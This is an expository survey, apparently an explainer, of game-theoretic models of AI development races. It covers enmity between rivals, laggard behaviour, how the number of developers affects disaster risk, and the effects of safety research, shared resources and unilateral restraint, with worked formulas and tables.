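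At an enmity of 0.3, the laggard's gain from the gamble is 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.03 and its loss is 0.11 × 0.7 = 0.077, so it waits. At an enmity of 0.8, the gain is 0.08 and the loss is 0.022, so it deploys. At that level of enmity, a disaster would be only slightly worse for the laggard than defeat. The gain and loss are equal at an enmity of 0.52. If the laggard's technology gave it only a 1 percent chance of winning, they would be equal at 0.92. A laggard therefore deploys only if it strongly wants to avoid defeat and its technology gives it some chance of winning.

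In one of the paper's examples, deploying at the limit of a state's knowledge carries an 11 percent risk of disaster, and deploying one level below it carries a 1 percent risk. A laggard that catches up by moving from level 1 to level 2 can therefore deploy something as powerful as before with a 1 percent risk instead of 11 percent, and it no longer faces near-certain defeat.

When enmity is very low, both states wait for full mastery and there is no risk. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard holds back until it draws level. Both states then deploy the weaker version, so a tie is more dangerous than a gap. When enmity is high and the laggard is capable, the laggard takes risks while it is behind, and the danger is greater than in a tie. The leader may also take more risk, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

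Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner near the end of a race. A runner level with a rival has a fair chance of winning honestly, and one far behind gives up, but one somewhat behind can win only by cutting a corner. They also suggest that Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with a new American weapon, whereas Russia might.

In the original model, by contrast, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, so a smaller lead always means more danger, whatever the enmity. The models disagree because they allow the second team to do different things. The original result is the better guide when a team that is behind has no chance of finishing first, but if that team could plausibly deploy something before the leader does, *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a danger that the original model leaves out.

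The model by Roussel and colleagues contains a similar laggard. In the outcome they call "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. If the leader would win 90 percent of the time when both are equally careful, and decisiveness is again 10, their formulas give this outcome for values of e between 0.21 and 0.51. Both states race above that range and pause below it.

The proof by Stafford and colleagues covers only certain ranges of risk and of the speed of progress, and they rely on numerical examples for much of the rest. They report that the pattern still holds if there is no perfectly safe level of knowledge, if a disaster harms mainly the state that causes it, and if more than two states compete.

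#### When safer technology makes the race more dangerous

Enmity affects the value of safety research too. In another of the paper's examples, one state leads at level 2, the other is at level 1, and enmity is 0.3. If the risk of disaster from an attempt at the limit of a state's knowledge is below about 17 percent, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard holds back. Above 20 percent, the leader waits too, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy only the weaker version.

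Research that lowered this risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make the whole race more dangerous even though each attempt would be safer, because both states would start to deploy versions that they had been avoiding. Economists call this response risk compensation. At an enmity of 0.6, the states are already willing to deploy at higher levels of risk, so the same research is less likely to change their behaviour and more likely to help. Safety research is thus most likely to backfire when the states are on fairly good terms. Even so, raising enmity never makes the least dangerous equilibrium safer, so this result does not support hostility.

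### Does a race need hostility?

Two papers from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, model the United States and China in terms of what each country stands to gain or lose. This helps to test whether developers on good terms have nothing to fear from a race, as the term "enmity" may suggest.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) includes no term for enmity. In its model, two countries each develop AGI at either a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to finish receives A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as loss of control, misuse or war. If only one accelerates, the other finishes first with probability x, which is less than one half.

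Say that A is 10, B is 4, c is 1 and x is 0.3. If both countries keep to the baseline, each expects 7. A country that accelerates alone expects 7.2, and its rival is left with 4.8. If both accelerate, each expects 6. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the other country does, so both accelerate and both end up worse off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in this model it occurs whenever

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

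Neither country in the example dislikes the other, but the numerator of the enmity ratio is A − B, the gap between coming first and coming second. If second place is worth 6 instead of 4, a country that accelerates alone expects 7.8, compared with 8 under the baseline. Keeping to the baseline is then stable if each country expects the other to do the same, although mutual acceleration also remains stable. If second place is worth as much as first, a country gains nothing by accelerating and may lose 1.

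The result also depends on how soon AGI is likely to arrive. In a second version of the game, the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds, and AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round. Until it arrives, both collect returns from ordinary AI. With the first set of numbers and a 10 percent chance of arrival per round, the baseline is stable under Abraham and colleagues' condition if it brings in 0.022 more per round than accelerating alone. When the prize is distant, a small advantage from careful development in the meantime can outweigh a large gap between first and second place.

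*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would achieve the highest economic growth by cooperating, but each sabotages the other. This hostility results from the payoffs. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Adding risks that build up over time and threaten both countries can create conditions for cooperation. This fits the enmity ratio, because a worse disaster increases its denominator.

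A race can therefore start without ill will, but only if teams are better off winning than losing. The difference can be very small. In the private-information version of the original model, an enmity of 0.1 is enough to produce a 39 percent risk of disaster. Better relations between two governments will not help much if the military and economic value of finishing first stays the same.

### Ways to lower enmity

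Armstrong and colleagues suggest that people can work to reduce enmity by building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging teams into joint projects, and agreeing on common aims. Only some of these measures act directly on enmity (e), while the others affect the race in different ways.

Agreeing on common aims is the most direct way to reduce enmity, e. If a rival would use its AI for purposes that a team shares, the rival's success is worth more to that team, and e falls. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* shows that a pledge to share profits would have the same effect without changing anyone's aims or feelings.

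The value of trust depends on what the teams trust each other to do. Enmity, e, is lower when teams trust that a victorious rival would treat the loser well. Trusting a rival to be careful during the race doesn't lower e, and whether it helps depends on the payoffs. In the first RAND example, a country that is certain of its rival's restraint still gains 0.2 by accelerating, so this trust changes nothing. When second place is worth 6, lack of trust is the obstacle, and a way to verify each other's conduct could keep both countries at the baseline.

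Sharing technology makes losing less painful, but it can also help the second team catch up, a drawback that Armstrong and colleagues do not mention. In the public-information version, a leader who is 0.3 ahead of a rival with an enmity of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.3. If sharing halves the rival's enmity but shrinks the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2. Sharing makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger percentage than it reduces the lead.

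Stafford and colleagues argue that a narrower gap can be an advantage, because a capable and hostile laggard may become more careful once it catches up. Their model implies that other countries could sometimes reduce the danger by helping the laggard draw level, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They advise caution about both. A laggard with poor technology becomes more dangerous as it starts to catch up, so help that stops halfway could do harm. They think it may be more effective to create institutions that build trust between rivals, or to use rewards and penalties to keep both from deploying an especially risky technology.

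Merging two teams reduces enmity more than any of these measures, because members of a joint project no longer lose when their former rival succeeds. It also leaves one fewer team in the race, which has separate effects.

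## More teams: the original result and a model in which two rivals are worst

In most versions of the original model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous even if enmity stays the same. Armstrong and colleagues therefore see mergers as the most helpful way to influence the number of teams.

### From two teams to ten

For enmity 1 and μ = 1, the risk formulas give these figures:

| Number of teams | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
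|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 10 | 90% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The first few extra teams do most of the damage, but the reason differs from column to column.

When teams know no capabilities, a small cut in safety gains a team the same amount however many rivals it has. The team loses less from the cut when it has more rivals, because the cut puts at risk the wins it would have had anyway. Those are half of all races with one rival, but only a fifth with four. The safety level a team chooses therefore falls from 0.5 with one rival to 0.2 with four.

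Adding a team can suddenly make a safe race risky. At enmity 0.5 and μ = 1, two teams both keep full safety without any agreement. With three teams, everyone's safety level falls to 0.67 and the risk is 33 percent. With five teams, the risk is 60 percent.

When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, e, whatever the number of teams. Extra teams matter only because they crowd the same range of capability, which narrows the lead on average. The average gap between the top two teams is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. In a single race, though, an extra team can increase safety. If two teams have capabilities of 0.50 and 0.45 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level is 0.05. A newcomer with a capability of 0.90 would lead by 0.40, so its safety level would be 0.40.

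The same reasoning shows that it matters which teams merge, a point Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose three teams have public capabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and enmity is 1. The leader's safety level is 0.1. If the top two merge and the joint team is as capable as the stronger of them, its lead and safety level are both 0.4. If the bottom two merge on the same terms, the lead is still 0.1 and the risk does not change.

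When each team knows only its own capability, adding rivals has two opposite effects on safety. A team of a given capability chooses less safety. At enmity 1, its safety level is half its capability against one rival and a fifth against four. But the winner is likely to be more capable, and more capable teams choose more safety. The best of five teams averages 83 percent of the maximum capability, compared with 67 percent for the best of two. At μ = 1 the first effect is larger, and the winner's average safety level falls from 0.33 with two teams to 0.17 with five.

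### When a larger field is safer

When μ is higher, having a stronger winner can matter more. Armstrong and colleagues explain this exception in a footnote. Under private information, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

However, the capability below which a team counts as weak rises with the number of teams. At enmity 0.5, a team keeps full safety against one rival if its capability is at least 1.5, but against four rivals it needs at least 3. The disaster risk is the chance that every team falls below this threshold, multiplied by the average risk in those races.

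| μ | Teams | Capability needed for full safety | Chance that all teams fall below it | Average risk if they do | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 25% | 33.3% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 100% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 9% | 33.3% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 7.8% | 16.7% | 1.3% |

At μ = 3, the threshold for five teams is the top of the range, so none of them keeps full safety. At μ = 5, each of the five has a 40 percent chance of reaching the threshold, and one such team is enough to make the race safe. The risks for two and five teams are equal when μ is about 3.8, where full safety lowers a team's score by roughly a quarter of the range of capability.

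By the same formulas, the crossing point is about 7.3 when enmity is 1 and about 1.2 when enmity is 0.1. Extra teams are more likely to reduce the risk if the teams are on good terms, because a friendly team keeps full safety at a lower level of capability.

The exception also fails when the number of teams is very large, which Armstrong and colleagues do not mention. Each extra team raises the threshold by e, while the top of the range stays fixed. At enmity 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3.0 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with four or five, but it rises to 4.8 percent with eight and 17 percent with ten.

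Armstrong and colleagues do not recommend splitting teams up to exploit this. They think it would help only in very specific situations, and the new teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

### A race in which every player finishes

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models a different kind of danger and reaches a different conclusion about the number of teams. The paper begins with the wartime atomic bomb projects in the United States and Germany. Physicists on both sides wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction that would destroy life on Earth. If so, either project could have endangered everyone by going too far, whether or not its side was winning the war.

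In Polborn's model, each of n players develops its own version of a risky technology and chooses a level of recklessness, x, between zero and some maximum. A higher x means less safety but a stronger technology. If any player's x reaches a critical level, which nobody knows in advance, a catastrophe strikes everyone. The disaster risk therefore depends only on the most reckless player's x.

If there is no catastrophe, all the players have a working technology and compete for a prize. The original model has no such stage.

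Polborn allots the prize through a Tullock contest, a standard model in economics named after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study rent-seeking, the effort that people spend on winning favours such as a monopoly. In its simplest form the contest works like a raffle: a player who holds a third of the tickets has a one-in-three chance of winning. The general form is a contest success function of the ratio type, in which each player's strength is raised to a power α before the shares are worked out:

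P(A wins) = x(A)^α / [sum of x^α over all players].

The power α measures how decisive the contest is. A player that is 10 percent more reckless than its only rival wins 57 percent of the time at α = 3 and 95 percent of the time at α = 30.

Winning is worth π to a player, surviving without the prize is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −1. Players can have different values of π. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American atomic bomb project, recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of ending humanity, which Polborn interprets as π = 0.

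These payoffs convert into the enmity of the original model, although Polborn does not make the conversion. The loss from coming second instead of first is π, and the loss from a catastrophe instead of a win is 1 + π, so

e = π / (1 + π).

In both models, e is the largest chance of catastrophe that a player would accept to turn certain defeat into victory. A prize of 0.1 corresponds to an enmity of 0.09, a prize of 1 to 0.5, and a prize of 4 to 0.8.

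### Why everyone matches the keenest player

Suppose player A chooses x = 10, player B chooses x = 8, and α is 3. B wins 34 percent of the time. If B moves up to 10, the disaster risk does not change, because A was already at 10, but B's chance of winning rises to 50 percent. Any player below the highest x can likewise improve its chance of winning without raising the disaster risk. In equilibrium, all players therefore choose the same x, even if some value the prize far less than others.

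A common level is stable if no player wants to leave it. No player wants to go lower, since that would reduce its chance of winning without making anyone safer. Going higher would improve a player's chance of winning but increase the danger for everyone, including that player. The catastrophe is equally bad for all players, but the better chance of winning is worth most to the player with the largest π. If that player doesn't want to go higher, no other player does either, and the level is stable.

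The keenest player's prize alone thus determines which levels are possible. A cautious player follows because its own restraint achieves nothing. This result depends on recklessness costing nothing. In Polborn's version where a stronger technology costs money, a player that values the prize much less than the keenest ones may settle for a lower level, but the keenest player still determines whether a common level is stable.

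### Why extra rivals reduce recklessness

At a given common level, the keenest player compares what it would gain and lose by being 1 percent more reckless than the rest. Its chance of winning would rise by

α × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n) percentage points.

The last two factors are a player's chances of winning and of losing when all players are level. Their product is largest when both are one half, which happens with two players. At α = 3, being 1 percent more reckless adds 0.75 percentage points to a player's chance of winning against one rival and 0.48 against four. With more players, a small advantage over each rival is less likely to be enough to beat them all.

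The loss hardly depends on n. In a catastrophe, a player loses 1 by not surviving, plus π/n, the value of its chance at the prize. As Polborn puts it, "dead is dead", however many others die. With a prize of 0.1, the loss is 1.05 with two players and 1.02 with five. Going from two players to five cuts the gain by about a third and the loss by about 3 percent, so the players settle at a lower level of recklessness.

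An ordinary Tullock contest, in which effort costs money and there is no catastrophe, has a similar pattern. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, shows that each contestant spends less as the number of contestants rises, but total spending increases. In the raffle version, each spends 25 percent of the prize's value with two contestants and 16 percent with five, while the total rises from 50 to 80 percent. Polborn's result therefore requires the danger to depend on the highest individual level. If it depended on the total, a larger field could easily be more dangerous.

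In Polborn's worked example, the disaster risk is proportional to x. Setting the gain equal to the loss then gives the risk in the least dangerous equilibrium:

risk / (1 − risk) = απ(n − 1) / [n(n + π)].

For a prize of 0.1 and α = 3, the right-hand side with two players is 0.3/4.2, or 0.071, which gives a risk of 6.7 percent. With five players it is 1.2/25.5, or 0.047, which gives a risk of 4.5 percent. At α = 30, the risk falls from 41.7 percent with two players to 32 percent with five. Even 32 percent is high for players who value winning at only a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe.

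The formula compares only small steps, and a player might prefer a large one. Suppose five players are at the 32 percent level with α = 30, and one of them becomes 10 percent more reckless. The risk increases to 35.2 percent, but that player's chance of winning, if all survive, rises from 20 to 81 percent. Its expected payoff improves from −0.306 to −0.299, so the 32 percent level is not an equilibrium. The table compares the formula with a calculation that allows steps of any size, which is not in Polborn's paper.

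| Players | α = 3, formula | α = 3, any step | α = 30, formula | α = 30, any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 40.5% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 5.3% | 35.4% | 39.1% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32.0% | 38.0% |

Risk is still highest with two players, but at α = 30 adding three more lowers it by less than 4 percentage points instead of almost 10.

High powers cause problems in ordinary contests too. Jia and colleagues note that economists often keep the power at 1 or below to ensure that an equilibrium exists. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) proves that if the power is above 2 for every contestant, there is no equilibrium in which each chooses a definite level of effort. Polborn's model avoids this failure because a player saves nothing by dropping out, but large upward steps still have to be checked.

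### Larger prizes, and why the two models disagree

Polborn proves that two is the worst number only for prizes of at most 1, which means an enmity of at most 0.5. With larger prizes, the second part of the loss, π/n, becomes important. Each player in a large field has only a small chance at the prize, so it has less to lose from a catastrophe. By the same small-step test, although Polborn does not work this out, the worst number of players is close to

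1 + √(1 + π).

The race is most dangerous with three players when the prize is between 1 and 5, and with four when it is between 5 and 11. As enmity approaches 1, the prize grows without limit and each extra player makes the race more dangerous, as in the table for the original model. At enmity 1 and α = 3, the risk in Polborn's example would be 60 percent with two players and 71 percent with five.

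Polborn considers the limit on the prize mild. A player with a prize of 1 would be indifferent between safely coming second and tossing a coin for victory or catastrophe, and almost everyone would refuse that bet. The assumption seems reasonable for a company that would only earn less in second place, but less obviously so for a government that expects defeat to mean conquest.

At low enmity the models still disagree, and the main reason is whose recklessness causes the disaster. A team in the original model endangers only its own wins, and the more rivals it has, the fewer wins it puts at risk. A reckless player in Polborn's model endangers itself whether it wins or loses. If Polborn's example is changed so that only the winner's recklessness counts, the formula becomes

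risk / (1 − risk) = αe(n − 1)/n.

For a prize of 0.1 and α = 3, the risk now rises from 12 percent with two players to 18 percent with five. Extra rivals previously lowered the risk in the same contest with the same prize.

Adding firms can still increase risk when every firm can cause the danger, as it does in 2026 models by Gan and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn.

### Which equilibrium, and who joins

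All the percentages so far for Polborn's model describe the least dangerous equilibrium. Full recklessness by everyone is also an equilibrium, whatever the number of players, because when all the others are at the maximum, one player's restraint lowers its chance of winning without reducing the risk. In the example, every level of recklessness shared by all players between these two is also an equilibrium. Two players with a prize of 0.1 and α = 3 could therefore end up at any risk from 6.7 percent to the risk at full recklessness.

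Polborn follows Hirshleifer's argument that players in this situation will naturally settle on the equilibrium that is best for all of them. Polborn adds that this is the only equilibrium left if players take turns and can see what the others have done. Developers who work in secret cannot see this, so they cannot be sure of reaching that equilibrium. If one player moves up by mistake, all the others have a reason to follow, and a larger field has more players who could make that mistake.

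Polborn shows that for any positive prize, however small, no equilibrium is safer than full recklessness if the contest is decisive enough. For example, with two players, a prize of 0.1 and a 50 percent risk at the maximum level, there is no safer equilibrium once α exceeds 42.

The comparison between two players and five also assumes that the keenest player is equally keen in both cases. In reality, newcomers may be keener than anyone already in the race, and a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptionally keen. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a similar effect in a model where some teams always take precautions and others never do. A larger group is more likely to include a team that never does, and that team then wins the race, so regulation is needed under a wider range of conditions.

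In Polborn's model, a third player can raise the risk by valuing winning only slightly more than the other two. With two players, a prize of 0.1 and α = 3, the risk is 6.7 percent. A third player with the same prize or a smaller one lowers it to 6.1 percent, while one with a prize of 0.3 raises it to 15.4 percent because the other two match the newcomer's recklessness. At a prize of 0.111, the third player leaves the risk unchanged. Polborn concludes that a diversity of developers is not necessarily bad for safety, but in this example that holds only if the newcomer values winning at most about 11 percent more than the existing players.

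## More firms when resources are limited and the hazard is shared

In the original model and in Polborn's, a newcomer takes no resources from the teams already in the race. Real developers compete for the same chips, engineers and investors, so another firm may leave the rest with less to spend. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider an industry in which firms divide a fixed pool of resources. Gan assumes instead that every company keeps its own computing power no matter how many others join. In both models, having more firms increases the danger, but for different reasons.

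### A fixed pool of resources

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm splits scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

A smaller model, not from the paper, shows how this can happen. Each firm spends a share f of its resources on speed, and its chance of reaching AGI first is its share of all the spending on speed. If it gets there first, the probability of disaster is f. A safe win is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the others, and a disaster is worth −100 to every firm, so enmity is 0.5. A world without AGI is worth 0.

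A firm that moves a little more money to speed takes wins from its rivals but makes its own wins more dangerous. For equal firms, the gain and the loss balance when

f / (1 − f) = e(n − 1)/n.

This is the formula from the winner-only version of Polborn's example, with α equal to 1.

| Firms | Share spent on speed, and disaster risk | Expected payoff in the race | Expected payoff after dropping out |
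|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −20 |
| 4 | 27% | −9 | −25 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 | −27 |
| 10 | 31% | −24 | −31 |

If the pool is 100 units, two firms together spend 20 on speed and 80 on safety, while ten firms together spend 31 and 69. Safety spending falls even though the pool is the same size because, as in the original model, a firm with more rivals wins less often and so has less to lose from a disaster.

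### Racing toward a prize with negative expected value

The third column falls to zero at three firms and is negative beyond that. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a similar critical market size in their own model. The expected payoff from achieving AGI is positive below that size and negative above it, yet firms still race when it is negative.

The last column shows why no firm leaves. With five firms in the small model, each would prefer that nobody built AGI, since that is worth 0 and the race is worth −14. But if one firm drops out, the other four keep racing, so it still faces a 27 percent risk of disaster with no chance of the prize, and leaving is worth −27. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, quotes one of them, Wioletta Dziuda, as saying that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

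*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar trap for two players. Both suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when each player compares its options. It nearly cancels out in the small model too, where a firm faces a 29 percent risk inside a five-firm race and 27 percent outside it. The firm's choice therefore depends mostly on its chance of winning.

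A worse disaster would make the firms more careful but would not stop them from racing. If every firm lost 1,000 in a disaster instead of 100, five firms would spend only 7 percent of their resources on speed. Each would then expect −49 if it raced and −64 if it stayed out, so all five would still race.

The original model cannot produce this result because it has no payoff for a world without AI. Every race in it ends in a safe success or a disaster, so a team never compares these outcomes with having no race.

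According to UChicago Harris, the trap may explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while investing billions of dollars in the technology. It may also explain why they call for regulation, since a firm that dislikes the race but would do worse by quitting can gain from a rule that slows everyone.

### Why more resources can help or harm

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When the number of firms is below the critical market size, extra resources can also reduce the risk once AGI arrives, because developers can spend more on safety as well as on speed. Above that size, extra resources increase the risk. The small model cannot show this change, because its disaster risk depends only on how firms divide their money, not on how much they have.

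This complicates proposals to limit developers' access to computing power, because a limit that lowers the risk among many firms could raise it among two or three. Dziuda therefore suggests combining measures that keep the number of competitors low with support for those that remain. It is hard to tell which side of the critical size an industry is on. In the small model, that depends on how firms value a safe win and a disaster, which outsiders can hardly observe.

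UChicago Harris reports that adding a government project that put safety before speed could improve the outcome in the model, partly by encouraging private competitors to be more cautious. In Polborn's earlier model, the effect of a newcomer also depended on how badly it wanted to win.

### How speed becomes dangerous in Gan's model

Each company in Gan's model puts a fixed 5 percent of its computing power into safety research and chooses a research share, x, for making its AI more capable. The rest serves customers, whose payments Gan leaves out of the companies' payoffs. Each company's shares stay the same throughout the race.

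A company that halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent arrives after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is this small because the company's computing power doubles every six months whatever it does, so a slower company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

Gan calls the monthly rate of catastrophe the hazard. The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 therefore means a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Part of the hazard comes from using a powerful AI, and part from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows.

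Safety research reduces both parts. In the calibration, a year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A slower company reaches each stage with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer there. Gan calls the net benefit of one more month of delay the value of a month, V, measured as the reduction in the cumulative hazard, H. If V is 1 percent, an extra month lowers H by 0.01.

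V is positive in the calibration and rises with the research share, so delay helps most when companies are moving fast. If safety research produced no knowledge, V would be negative. Delay would then only prolong exposure to danger, and even companies acting together would not slow down.

### Deriving the racing condition

Whether a company accepts another month of delay depends on what it gains by arriving earlier. The model describes this using n, the number of companies, and four other symbols.

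- r is the monthly discount rate, the percentage by which a payoff loses value if it comes a month later.
- Π is a commercial prize that only one company wins, and B is what each company is worth without it, provided there is no catastrophe.
- κ is the decisiveness of the contest for the prize. Each month of lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^κ.

The prize's share of the whole industry's value is

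π = Π / (Π + nB).

A company's payoff is the probability of no catastrophe times the discount for its arrival date times its expected stake. Because the three factors are multiplied, their percentage changes can be added. Suppose that all n companies have the same research share and one of them speeds up slightly. The changes below are per month gained.

The extra speed raises the cumulative hazard of that company's AI by V. But each company's AI contributes only 1/n of the industry's hazard, so the probability of avoiding a catastrophe falls by V/n.

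Arriving earlier makes the payoff worth r more. It also raises the company's chance of winning from 1/n by κ × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n), as in Polborn's contest. Multiplying this increase in probability by the prize, Π, and dividing by the expected stake, Π/n + B, gives a percentage gain of κ(n − 1)π/n.

At the equilibrium the cost equals the gain:

V/n = r + κ(n − 1)π/n.

Multiplying both sides by n gives Gan's condition:

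V = nr + κ(n − 1)π.

A racing company accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least the amount on the right-hand side.

A common rule on research shares has a much lower threshold. All the companies speed up or slow down together, so they take all of V into account, and no company's chance of winning changes. The condition is then V = r.

In the baseline, n is 3, r is 0.25 percent a month, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5. The racing hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month, compared with 0.25 percent under the common rule. The contest for the prize accounts for most of the difference.

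### Two, three and four companies

An extra company raises the hurdle in two ways. Each company causes a smaller part of the total hazard, so it ignores more of the harm from its own speed. Each also has one more rival to take the prize from. The prize's share of industry value falls because the total includes one more surviving company, but not by enough to offset the extra rival. The table assumes the prize is worth three times as much as a company without it.

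| Companies | Prize share, π | Hurdle, % a month | Research share | Months to finish | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The risk stops rising once there are four companies only because they can't go any faster. They already use 95 percent of their computing power for capability research and the other 5 percent for safety research.

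These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of real risk. The row for three companies is an input. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the research share of 50 percent and chose κ so that three racing companies would settle at that share. Only the other rows are results, and they show how much the outcome would change if the number of companies were different.

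Gan also tries a lower starting risk of 25 percent. Three racing companies then have a hurdle of 1.7 percent a month, still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. If the starting risk is below about 11.8 percent, no value of κ makes three companies choose a research share of 50 percent. They would go faster than that even without a contest for the prize. Gan puts the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers at 5 to 10 percent, which is below this limit. But those surveys don't assume a full-speed race, so the risk in such a race should be higher.

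The fixed safety effort also matters. Gan tests this by raising every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent. Racing companies respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, which is all they have left after safety work, and the risk falls only from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4 percent.

Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to have little effect on speed. The accord commits the companies to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI.

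### A fixed hazard for each company

In the baseline, each company's AI contributes 1/n of the hazard, so each existing company's AI becomes less dangerous when a newcomer arrives. Gan chose this to isolate how the number of companies affects incentives, because five companies are then exactly as dangerous as two moving at the same speed. But a new competitor does not make an existing company's AI safer, so a fixed hazard for each company seems more realistic.

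Gan considers that case too. Each company's AI now contributes a third of H, as it did with three companies, however many there are. The cost of speed in the derivation is V/3 instead of V/n, and the condition becomes

V = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/n)π.

The first term no longer depends on n. The second is highest with three companies and falls after that. With more rivals, each company's expected share of the prize shrinks, but it still stands to lose the same B, its value without the prize. A player in a large field in Polborn's model is in a similar position.

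The table applies Gan's formulas and calibration to this case. The figures for two, four and five companies are not in the paper.

| Companies | Hurdle, % a month | Research share | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 35% | 56% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 8.0 | 44% | 83% |
| 5 | 7.5 | 35% | 87% |

With five companies, each is as cautious as it would be with two, but together they generate two and a half times the cumulative hazard. Gan likewise finds that the total risk rises with every added company from one to five, although the model doesn't guarantee this for other numbers. Watching a single company could therefore be misleading, because it might slow down after a fourth competitor arrives while the industry as a whole becomes more dangerous.

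### When one firm holds back

If a race is this harmful, a responsible firm might slow down unilaterally. The benefit of slowing down depends partly on how its rivals respond, and the models differ on that.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals also slow down if the firm's commitment is credible. UChicago Harris adds that every firm can end up better off. The small model from earlier in this section gives the same result. Suppose one of its two firms commits to spending 10 percent of its resources on speed instead of 20. The rival's best reply is to cut its own share from 20 to about 15 percent, and the disaster risk falls from 20 to 13 percent. The committed firm's expected payoff rises from 20 to 22, and its rival's rises from 20 to 38. The committed firm gains despite winning less often, because a rival's win is now less likely to end in disaster. The rival gains far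 more, so each firm would prefer the other to make the commitment.

In Gan's model, when one company slows down, its rivals may slow down or speed up. They become more likely to win the prize, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But a rival whose chance of winning is well below one half can also gain more from a small lead as that chance approaches one half, which is a reason to speed up.

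For a small amount of restraint, Gan shows that rivals slow down if

Π/B > n(n − 2)

and speed up if the prize is smaller than that. With two companies the threshold is zero, so the rival slows down whatever the prize. With three companies the prize has to be worth more than 3 times B, with four more than 8 times, and with five more than 15 times. Restraint is thus less likely to spread in a crowded industry.

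The baseline has three companies and a prize of exactly 3 times B, so a very small cut in one company's research has almost no effect on the others. Larger cuts do make them slow down:

| Research share of the restrained company | Research share of its two rivals | Catastrophe probability | Catastrophe probability if all three adopt the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
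| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The last row uses the share that would be best for the three companies together. Even a company that almost stops its research achieves only 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. By Gan's figures, the risk would be about 61 percent if the two rivals kept their research at 50 percent. About 14 of the 18 points by which the risk falls therefore come from the restrained company's own AI, and only about 4 come from its rivals' response.

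A common rule works better than caution by one company, which removes only one of the three sources of danger. A voluntary promise by all three companies would also fail, because each would gain by breaking it. At a research share of 0.06 percent, another month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by only 0.25 percent, far less than the 8.3 percent a racing company requires to delay.

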